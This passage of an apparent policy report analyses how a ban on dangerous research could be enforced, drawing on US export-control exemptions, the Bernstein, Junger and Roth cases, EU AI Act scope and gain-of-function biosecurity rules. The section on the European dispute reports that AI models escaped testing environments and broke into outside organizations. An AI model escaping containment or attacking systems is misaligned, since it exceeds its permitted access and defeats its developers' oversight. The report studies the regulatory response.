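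The exclusion depends on the terms under which people work and hardly at all on their subject, so it is unusually easy to apply. A university compliance officer who knows nothing about plasma physics can check whether a contract lets the sponsor approve publications. Research normally loses the exclusion under such a clause, or under a national security restriction on which foreign nationals may take part or see the results. A short review to protect a patent, or to remove confidential information that the sponsor supplied, does not affect the exclusion.

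The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. Controlled equipment remains controlled, and so does controlled technology that a company lends to the laboratory. The hospital's project could therefore pass in and out of the exclusion without any change in its science:

| Change to the hospital's project | Is the method still fundamental research? | What follows under US export rules |
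|---|---|---|
| The group plans to publish everything | Yes | The method is outside the regulations |
| A chip maker funds the work and may briefly delay the paper to file a patent | Yes | No change |
| The chip maker lends confidential design files | Yes, but the files are not | Foreign students may need a licence to see the files |
| The chip maker gains the right to veto publication | No | The group must classify the method, which may well turn out to be EAR99 |
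| A defense agency funds a version for targeting drones and bars foreign students | No | The Munitions List probably covers the new technical data, and sharing it with foreign students would require a licence |

In the fourth row, the group loses its exclusion but may still not need a licence, because losing an exemption only means that the remaining questions have to be answered. An enforcer should record the loss of an exemption separately from its decision on whether the ban applies, or it will start treating secrecy as proof that the ban does apply.

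### Encryption: when the controlled item is a text

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition. After he sued in 1995, it clarified that his academic paper was not a munition, but it continued to control the source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit.

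A federal district court held in 1996 that source code was speech, and later that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on it. At the end of that year, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, but the controls still covered code on the internet. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court again found for Bernstein, but the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government issued new rules in January 2000 that let people post publicly available encryption source code after notifying officials. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

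Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, had a similar problem when he wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing code but would need a licence for the electronic version. A district court sided with the government, reasoning that code makes a computer do something. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that what the code does could justify some regulation.

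Neither case gives researchers an absolute right to publish dangerous code, but they suggest that an American ban on publishing research would face constitutional challenges that a ban on running an experiment might avoid. The controls also looked arbitrary because they treated printed and electronic code differently, even though anyone could type in the printed code. The order of review still reflects the dispute. Publicly available software is generally out of scope, but BIS makes an exception for certain encryption software unless the corresponding source code meets set conditions.

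### Roth: when open science becomes a weapons project

John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, had published on plasma physics for decades. In the mid-2000s he worked under a US Air Force contract, held by a local company called Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to use plasma actuators to control airflow over the wings of military drones. The contract carried export-control restrictions, but Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data. In 2006 he also took project material to China after the university's export control officer had warned him not to.

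A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the government should have had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Roth* (2011), holding that it was enough to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

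Roth's plasma research became illegal to share when he applied it to a particular military aircraft under a contract that restricted the results, not when it reached some level of sophistication. He had plenty of signs that this had happened, so the case is a poor example of a scientist caught out by a vague rule. It better supports checking a project again whenever its funding, participants or application changes, because an exemption that was valid in the first year of a professor's research may no longer apply in the third.

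### Intrusion software: when defenders need the controlled tool

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to coordinate their export controls. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures on a device, and that also extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to systems for creating, delivering or operating such software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

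BIS published a draft US version in May 2015, which alarmed security researchers. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it, then explains the program to the company that made the vulnerable product. If the company's engineers are abroad, that explanation could be an export of technology for developing intrusion software. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands of licences.

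The exemption for published information didn't solve this, because responsible researchers keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. The information they were sharing was therefore unpublished and needed a licence. They would have been in a stronger legal position if they had posted the flaw online, where criminals could read it.

BIS did not finalize the draft, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exclude technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". BIS issued revised rules in 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The negotiators had first tried to define dangerous tools by their technical functions, but attackers and defenders need many of the same functions, so they fixed the text by exempting two recognizable activities. For a ban on AI research, a comparable exemption might cover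 reporting a dangerous capability to the model's developer, even if the report contains otherwise prohibited information.

### Model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration applied the order of review to AI models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion created a control-list entry for *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The entry covered the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. It excluded published weights because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

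In May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. That left model weights under the general export rules. Weights that anyone can download count as published and are out of scope, while a company with unpublished weights has to work through the ordinary questions. On the same day, BIS issued guidance warning that exporters of advanced chips and computing services may need a licence if they know that a customer will use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries, including China. BIS thus shifted its emphasis from the model to its expected use and user.

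The withdrawn entry would have given developers a strange incentive to release their weights publicly. Doing so would have freed the weights from control, even though it would also have made them available to the countries the rule was meant to keep them from.

### The European dispute over laboratory testing

Export controls presume that an item stays where it is until somebody sends it, but some AI models did not in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that in September Google described a similar incident involving three companies.

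The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers objected that the Act did not apply, because the incidents took place during research.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act has two relevant exemptions. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

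The exemption for scientific research is probably too narrow to settle the matter. Under a recital in the EU AI Act, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the law. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the exemption's "sole purpose" condition excludes general models that a company also uses for other things. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so he borrows from EU chemicals law, which separates scientific research, done under controlled conditions and with less than one tonne a year, from research to develop a product. By that distinction, training a small model to study deception would count as scientific, while improving the use of AI chips would count as product research. The hospital's method looks more like product research. Pistillo acknowledges problems with both criteria, scale and purpose. The Large Hadron Collider is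 scientific research despite its enormous scale, and general knowledge from a purely scientific project may later improve a product.

Most of the argument therefore concerns testing before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed both remarks from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

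Scannell's reading of the text is more natural if a model was still in development and used only for tests. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing in terms of planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in is hard to describe that way.

The Commission has a better argument if the developer was already using the model for its own work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Pistillo argues that making a system available to a company's own staff can amount to putting it into service, which ends the exemption for earlier research. But the definition of putting into service refers to use "in the Union", so it may not cover a model used only in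 California offices. The Commission might rely on European staff who used the model or its output.

It has also told Soares that duties to reduce systemic risk last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Failures in testing would then be relevant, but only if the Act covers the model. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that there was no clear consensus about models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around when something enters the market.

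By 6 December 2026 the dispute was still open. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales, so both companies have good reason to contest the law's scope before they discuss what went wrong.

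Legislators could have avoided much of this by exempting each laboratory test only while it stayed inside an approved environment. The official's position would be sensible as a rule of that kind, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of a law that doesn't contain the condition.

Publication can also have opposite effects in the two systems. Publishing software usually takes it out of US export controls. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that in Europe, putting a working demonstration on a website may turn a research result into a regulated AI system. Each approach suits its purpose, since export controls are meant to protect open exchange and the AI Act regulates products that people can use, but neither was written to prevent dangerous discoveries.

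### Whether exemptions should come first

Deciding exemptions first saves time, because a clerk can check a contract or a publication plan much faster than experts can forecast a result. It also makes decisions predictable, so researchers can arrange their work to stay exempt, and most of them will never have to explain it to an official. The approach protects open science from an enforcer tempted to inspect everything, and it gives courts a definite question to review.

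The main objection is that openness does not make a dangerous result safe. NSDD-189 rests largely on the judgment that the United States gains more from open research than its rivals do. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence research don't want anyone to have the result, so releasing it to everyone at the same time does not reassure them. If the hospital's method would halve the cost of training a dangerous system, publishing it is the worst thing the group could do.

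The Netherlands confronted this objection in 2012. The Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams behind the H5N1 bird flu experiments, that he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, partly because it did not accept that the work was exempt as basic scientific research. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. EU export rules exempt a narrower range of research than the American exclusion, which also covers applied work. The BIS glossary defines "basic scientific research" in similarly narrow terms, as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". With an exemption based on purpose, officials can at least examine a dangerous paper before it is published, but scientists must then argue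 about whether their aims are practical.

The objection is strong against exempting research that somebody intends to publish, but weak against exempting information that is already public. Once a method is on thousands of computers, an enforcer gains almost nothing by prohibiting researchers from discussing it, and wastes effort on people who pose no additional danger. Control can still work before publication, which may be the last chance for it. US export rules put both kinds of information outside their scope, which is reasonable for a system meant to protect scientific exchange, but a ban on dangerous research should treat them differently.

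Export law can limit an exemption without abolishing it. Besides the exception for encryption, BIS keeps certain software and technology for producing firearms under control even when they are publicly available. A separate prohibition on supporting weapons proliferation applies to Americans even when the information is exempt, so a professor who is free to publish a paper may still be barred from helping a foreign missile program use it.

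A research ban could use both devices. Its enforcer would first check jurisdiction and clear work that uses only published methods. It would also exempt most other open research, unless the plan showed one of a few published warning signs, such as a widely applicable training method. A project with such a sign would go to expert review whether or not its authors planned to publish. The hospital group's plan to publish would then be a reason to review its method promptly, before publication.

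## Judging what an experiment might produce: biosecurity review

When an enforcer sends a project to expert review, the reviewers have to predict what the work will produce. Biologists have made predictions like this for about twenty years by asking whether a planned experiment is likely to make a virus, bacterium or toxin more dangerous. The US government has rewritten its test for such experiments several times, usually after an argument about research that the previous version did not clearly cover.

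### From lists of pathogens to expected results

The 2004 National Research Council report that gave biosecurity its usual definition of dual-use research also named seven "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help somebody turn it into a weapon. The report called for scientists to review such experiments beforehand, not for a ban.

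The list was only advice until the dispute over H5N1 bird flu. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the two studies at the center of the dispute. They tested airborne spread in ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in respiratory disease research. Supporters valued the studies because they identified mutations that might let the virus spread through the air in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the work. A federal advisory board first asked journals to leave out key details, then relented, and both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped their experiments until January 2013.

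Under rules that the government issued in 2012 and extended to research institutions in 2014, a project needed extra oversight if it met three conditions: it used one of 15 named agents and toxins, reviewers could reasonably expect it to produce one of seven effects, and somebody could directly misuse the results to do serious harm. Checking the list of agents took minutes, so most laboratories never had to predict what their experiments would produce. But the list didn't include tuberculosis or any coronavirus.

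In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

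The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen had pandemic potential if it was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make many of them severely ill. ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the reviews, explains in *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* that the framework applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of such a pathogen. It did not apply to pathogens found in nature, however dangerous. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS standardize the terms it used to identify these projects, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

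COVID-19 revealed a gap in the framework, because a virus with a low fatality rate had caused a global disaster. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the advisory board wanted reviews to extend beyond highly lethal pathogens. According to The Dispatch, many researchers thought the board's later proposals went too far and might affect work on common cold viruses. A new policy issued in May 2024 covered any enhanced pathogen that might seriously threaten public health, "regardless of its progenitor agent", so starting from a mild strain would no longer exempt a project from review. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, found the policy clearer than the old guidance and graded it A minus. But President Trump issued an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, just as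 the policy was due to take effect, and NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the order's definitions would apply instead.

| Rule | Pathogens covered | Result that matters | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 list | Any | One of seven experiments of concern | Advice to review the work |
| 2012–2014 rules | 15 listed agents and toxins | One of seven effects, with potential for serious misuse | Extra oversight |
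| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harm or spread in mammals | No funding for the time being |
| 2017 framework | Those likely to cause a severe pandemic | An enhanced version of the pathogen | Review by HHS |
| 2024 policy | Any, if the result has pandemic potential | A significant threat to health or security | Review by institution and government |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | One of seven outcomes, with possible societal consequences | Suspension |
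| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | One of seven outcomes, with possible negative societal consequences | No federal funding |

Over these two decades, the list of pathogens disappeared and the consequences became more severe. A vague test does limited damage if it only leads to further review, but the vagueness matters much more when the test decides whether a laboratory loses its funding.

### What the 2026 definition covers

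Under the July 2026 policy of the United States Government, DGOF research has to meet two conditions. It must be work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". In plain terms, the outcomes are:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules);
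2. weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it avoid detection;
4. making the agent hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

None of these outcomes has a minimum size, and the fifth includes changes in either direction. For example, a scientist who weakens a virus to make a vaccine may well change which tissues it infects. The list therefore covers a good deal of ordinary microbiology, and reviewers have to rely on the condition about societal consequences to exclude most of it.

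"Seeks" is a test of purpose, but it can refer to a researcher's immediate aim or final goal. Suppose a laboratory obtains drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to find out which genes protect them, so that chemists can design a better drug. Its immediate aim is to get resistant bacteria, and its final goal is better treatment. If only the final goal counts, almost nobody seeks a forbidden outcome, as even the H5N1 researchers wanted to protect people. Reviewers should probably count the immediate aim, but then the tuberculosis study meets the first condition too.

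"Achieves" doesn't help reviewers judge a proposal, because it concerns what has already happened. It means a project can become prohibited partway through, when an experiment has a surprising result. The researchers must then stop immediately and report the result within 24 hours.

The 2026 wording, "substantial risk", covers dangerous results that are unintended but foreseeable. The 2025 order covered only research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome, as NIH's second *Implementation Update* explained in June 2025. It therefore did not clearly cover a careless experiment with a high chance of accidentally producing a more transmissible virus until the experiment produced one. The 2026 wording closes that gap, but it requires a forecast of what an experiment might produce.

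A lesser category, *potential DGOF research*, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and could have the same societal consequences. Agencies may fund it after an independent body reviews it and confirms that it isn't DGOF. The policy doesn't define "could potentially result", but its "non-trivial likelihood" test for the similar phrase "has the potential" rules out results that are possible but highly unlikely. Applying that threshold to both phrases makes sense, because otherwise a project would need review for any conceivable result.

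Neither "substantial" nor "non-trivial" has a number attached, so two universities can agree on an experiment's risk and still classify it differently. In an invented example, one university takes "non-trivial" to mean at least a 1 percent chance and "substantial" to mean at least 10 percent, while another uses 5 and 30 percent. If experts at both agree that an experiment has a 3 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible, the first university would send it for review and the second would clear it. If they agree that the chance is 20 percent, the first would treat the experiment as banned and the second would send it for review.

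Reviewers have little data for calculating probabilities, which is one reason to avoid numbers. The Congressional Research Service points out that no single repository collects reports of laboratory accidents, and that some researchers doubt whether anyone can reliably compare the risks and benefits of this work. Others reply that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data. Even a rough numerical threshold, such as one chance in twenty, would let two reviewers tell whether they disagreed about the virus or about the meaning of "substantial", though it would not make their forecasts more accurate.

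The requirement for a risk mitigation plan is also ambiguous. Researchers must submit the plan before the independent review of potential DGOF work, but the policy's definition says it is not a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this would require researchers to redesign every such project until the possibility of a listed outcome was trivial. The ban would then effectively begin at the lower threshold, and reviewers could require changes to projects but never approve them as submitted. This seems to conflict with the policy's own table, which lists potential DGOF research as permissible after review. The agencies should say which reading they intend.

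### Weighing medical benefit inside the definition

According to a footnote to the phrase about societal consequences, some research will help develop vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures, and "this potential positive benefit should be weighed" against the possible harm. The footnote is part of the definition of DGOF research, so the benefit affects whether the ban applies. The ban could cover only one of two equally dangerous experiments because the other was more likely to lead to a vaccine.

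There is good reason to consider benefits somewhere, because some medical research deliberately gives a microbe one of the listed properties. GAO describes vaccines meant to spread by themselves through wild animals, including one against Ebola. The experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach people, but GAO still counted them as gain-of-function research of concern because they made certain animal-borne pathogens more infectious. A definition with no allowance for benefits might automatically prohibit such work. The 2012 rules had a narrower allowance, which excused research that weakened immunity if it had a clinical or agricultural justification.

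But experts disagree about the benefits even in hindsight. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said researchers had used it to test quickly whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. One skeptic said that companies develop medicines against diseases that appear in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there. If experts cannot agree on what past experiments contributed, a committee has little hope of predicting what a proposed one will contribute in ten years, and the applicant has every reason to be optimistic about it.

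Weighing benefits as part of the definition also hides the reason for a decision. When a committee concludes that a project isn't DGOF, outsiders can't tell whether it thought the experiment was safe or thought it was dangerous but worthwhile. The committee should first record whether the work is likely to have a listed outcome and how much harm could follow, and only then whether a medical benefit justifies an exception. The 2017 framework came closer to this, since NIH staff first identified the projects it covered and the department then weighed their risks and benefits. A project could be openly classified as an enhanced pathogen study and still be judged worth funding.

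### Four referrals, then more than forty suspensions

By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects for departmental review under the 2017 framework. GAO found that researchers or officials had modified three or removed parts of them to make them acceptable, and that HHS did not fund the fourth. ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists one of the four as a 2018 referral on how H7N9 bird flu viruses might come to spread through the air. NIH went on to fund that project.

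The count of four is far below the 200 to 300 proposals and projects that NIH supported each year on the agents covered by the 2012–2014 rules. But it probably leaves out some applicants who proposed work the framework covered, because NIH's infectious disease institute let applicants remove the part of a project that would need departmental review. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS did not publish how many projects applicants withdrew after referral. The framework may have deterred a good deal of research, or NIH may have overlooked a good deal, and the count doesn't show which.

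The 2025 order had a much wider effect. In June, NIH told its grant recipients that it would suspend projects meeting the order's definition and would not consider requests for exceptions. Recipients had twelve days to review their own work. By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. The group counted at least 22 awards for tuberculosis research among them. In a letter to the White House, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

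The list of suspended projects was longer than NIH's specialists had wanted. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's explanation, which it posted on X. The director's office had asked the infectious disease institute for every project that "could potentially fall under" the definition. Staff found those projects but removed the ones they decided were not dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's leaders considered this inappropriate because the order left the final decision to a later policy. Memoli therefore told the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

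The critics say Memoli overruled people who understood the science. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had judged safe. Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards fell under the outcome concerning resistance to treatment or detection. The group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacteria resist antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some were meant to weaken them. In a letter on behalf of 40 organizations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) complained that NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had conducted safely for more than 40 years.

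The staff asked which projects met the definition, which is how NIH's June notice described the suspensions, while the leaders asked which projects might meet it. The leaders' approach is reasonable if a pause is short and somebody soon makes a proper decision, since stopping a harmless study for a month does little harm and a dangerous one could do lasting damage in that time. But more than a year later, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all the flagged projects would remain paused until NIH had established its own requirements. A pause that long may be as bad as a ban for a laboratory that has to keep bacterial cultures alive and pay its staff.

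Comparing four referrals with more than 40 suspensions does not establish which regime was more accurate, because the two regimes covered different research. The 2017 framework concerned a small class of possible pandemic pathogens, while the 2025 order covered seven outcomes in any infectious agent or toxin. The wording alone does not seem to have determined how many projects were stopped, since NIH's specialists and leaders worked from the same definition and the same grants but produced lists of different lengths.

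### Enhanced compared with what?

A virus can be "enhanced" or "more transmissible" only relative to some other virus, so every version of the test depends on a comparison. Reviewers could compare the result with the *parent strain* the researchers started with, or with the *natural range*, which is everything related pathogens already do in the wild. Or they could compare it with the *most dangerous relative*, and call a virus enhanced only if it is more dangerous than every known member of its family. Two disputed experiments show how much this choice matters.

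The first took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, with NIH money channeled through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. Scientists at the institute made *chimeras*, viruses that combine genetic material from different strains. They put spike genes (which help a virus enter cells) from newly discovered bat coronaviruses into another bat virus, WIV1. In May 2016, during the funding pause, EcoHealth told NIH about two such chimeras and asked to test how well they infected mice carrying human genes.

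U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the review, using emails the campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. EcoHealth's director, Peter Daszak, argued that the viruses were only SARS-like, that nobody had shown WIV1 to infect people, and that a similar chimera had been weaker in an earlier study. One reviewer agreed that the work was "technically not covered by the pause", and several others wrote that they had no concerns. NIH gave permission within about a week of asking the committee, on condition that the scientists stop and report if a chimera grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain.

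EcoHealth reported in the project's fifth year that one of the chimeras had been far more infectious in the mice than WIV1 and had at times exceeded NIH's limit. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had not promptly stopped and reported the experiment. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.

Compared with the parent strain, the chimera was enhanced, and the reviewers' forecast was wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the study argue that it did not enhance transmissibility because the original virus could already infect human cells. They are also comparing the chimera with the parent strain, but on whether infection is possible rather than how well the virus grows. If the baseline were the natural range, no one could have given a confident answer, because scientists had sampled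 only some of the coronaviruses in bats. If it were SARS, the most dangerous relative, the reviewers would probably have cleared the work even after seeing the mouse results, which compared the chimera with WIV1 and did not show it to be worse than SARS.

NIH's condition was better than the rule it came from because it specified both a baseline and a number. Anyone with the growth data could tell that the chimera had passed the limit. The weakness was that NIH relied on the researchers to report it.

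The second experiment became public in October 2022. Researchers at Boston University had made a chimera, the original strain of the COVID-19 virus with the Omicron variant's spike, to learn whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. In a type of mouse especially vulnerable to the virus, the original strain killed every animal, the chimera killed 80 percent and Omicron killed none. We can infer little from these figures about death rates in humans. The Congressional Research Service cites one US estimate that 1.1 percent of COVID-19 cases are fatal.

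The university said the chimera was less dangerous than the original virus, while critics said it was far deadlier than Omicron, the variant then circulating. Both statements were true in mice, because they compared the chimera with different parent strains. The chimera looks enhanced next to either parent, since it was more lethal than Omicron and, because it carried Omicron's spike, better than the original strain at escaping immunity from vaccines. A reviewer who compares it only with the original strain, and only for lethality, will find no enhancement. University officials also said the study was outside the federal rules because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

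| Baseline | Wuhan chimera | Boston chimera |
|---|---|---|
| Parent strain | Enhanced: it grew far better than WIV1 in the mice | Enhanced: deadlier than one parent, better than the other at escaping immunity |
| Natural range | Unclear, because scientists had sampled too few bat viruses | Each trait already existed in nature, but perhaps not in this combination |
| Most dangerous relative | Not shown to be worse than SARS | Not enhanced in lethality: the original strain killed more mice |

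Comparing the result with the most dangerous relative is too lenient for a ban meant to prevent pandemics. It would let a laboratory turn a harmless virus into one nearly as bad as SARS, which no longer circulates among people. Comparing it with the natural range comes closest to showing what matters, whether the experiment adds a danger that the world does not already face. But reviewers can't observe the full range, and they would have to consider combinations of traits as well as single ones. The parent strain is usually easy to identify and test, but using it as the baseline catches many small changes of no importance to public health.

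That drawback could be large for tuberculosis research. If a laboratory obtains bacteria that resist an antibiotic, they are enhanced compared with the parent strain, even though resistance to many antibiotics is already common in patients. Treatment Action Group defends the suspended studies partly by arguing that they address resistance that "already exists". Most such studies would probably pass if the baseline were the natural range, but a study that produced resistance to a new drug that no known strain resists might not.

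A sensible procedure would use both baselines in turn. Reviewers would compare the expected result with each parent, trait by trait, and send the project for closer review if any listed trait were likely to increase. The closer review would consider whether the result would be worse than what people already face outside the laboratory. The Boston chimera and the tuberculosis studies would both have gone to closer review, but only a project that added to the danger would risk a ban. This procedure would require more reviews, which is tolerable if they are quick and if a flagged project can continue its uncontroversial parts in the meantime.

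The 2026 policy doesn't specify a baseline. The phrase "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent" suggests a comparison with the parent strain, but not which parent to use when there are two. The condition about societal consequences suggests judging the danger of the finished product, much as the 2024 policy did when it disregarded the progenitor. The same question would arise for the hospital's training method, which halves the computation the group used to need but might be no improvement on what a leading AI company already does.

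Jeffery Taubenberger, the acting head of NIH's infectious disease institute, said on a podcast in August 2025 that sensible experts could disagree about such cases "wherever you draw the line", as U.S. Right to Know reported. He was right about the two chimeras, but experts would disagree less about them if the rule named the strain to compare them with.

### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The government defends the policy by arguing that the possible benefits of some experiments clearly don't justify the risk, so nobody should do them anywhere. The Wuhan case also supports critics of the earlier reviews, because a small group of officials trusted an applicant's forecast that proved wrong. A prohibition with outside reviewers is a natural response to that. U.S. Right to Know quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University, who said the emails showed why past policies had failed and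 called for independent oversight.

Microbiologists mostly object to the breadth of the definition. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down several broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, the society says the experiments that raise safety concerns are "an extremely small subset" of gain-of-function work, which supports a narrow ban rather than no ban.

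Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases. Lipsitch is less certain of its effect, saying the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Both remarks appear in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Lipsitch's criticism is more telling because he has spent years asking for stricter rules and had cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

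His range is realistic. A lenient committee could accept that the H5N1 ferret experiments were meant to produce a more transmissible virus, but decide that their value for vaccines outweighed the danger and classify them as not DGOF. A strict committee could find that a tuberculosis study is meant to produce drug-resistant bacteria, imagine an escape that fills hospitals, give little weight to a drug that may never be developed, and prohibit the study. Both would be applying the same definition, and few people on either side of the debate would want both results. To prevent this, the agencies could publish guidance with a rough figure for each probability, the baseline, and an explanation of how they would classify a few real experiments, starting with these two.

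## When to clear, review or ban: weighing the two kinds of error

An enforcer that wants a figure for "substantial" risk can derive one from the harm that each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the ban covers a project, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a wrongful ban. If the enforcer clears the project, it expects a loss of *pM*, because clearing does harm only if the ban covers the project. If it bans the project, it expects a loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. Banning is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

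*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a miss (*M*) costs $10 million and a wrongful ban (*F*) costs $100,000. The threshold is *F*/(*M* + *F*), or about 1 percent, so the enforcer should stop a project even when it is 98 percent sure that the project is lawful.

Only the ratio of the harms from the two errors matters in setting the threshold. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged, so high stakes alone do not justify a strict or a lenient one. He also subtracts the private benefit of a harmful act from the harm that a prohibition avoids. In the same way, *M* should be the harm from a covered project minus any good it would do, such as making medical scans cheaper.

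### Why a review tier protects lawful research

Now suppose the enforcer can pay *R* for a full review that always gives the right answer. Reviewing costs *R* whatever the project turns out to be. It is cheaper to clear the project without review if *pM* is less than *R*, and cheaper to ban it without review if (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *R*. The enforcer should therefore:

- clear the project if *p* is below *R*/*M*;
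- ban it if *p* is above 1 − *R*/*F*;
- review it if *p* is in between.

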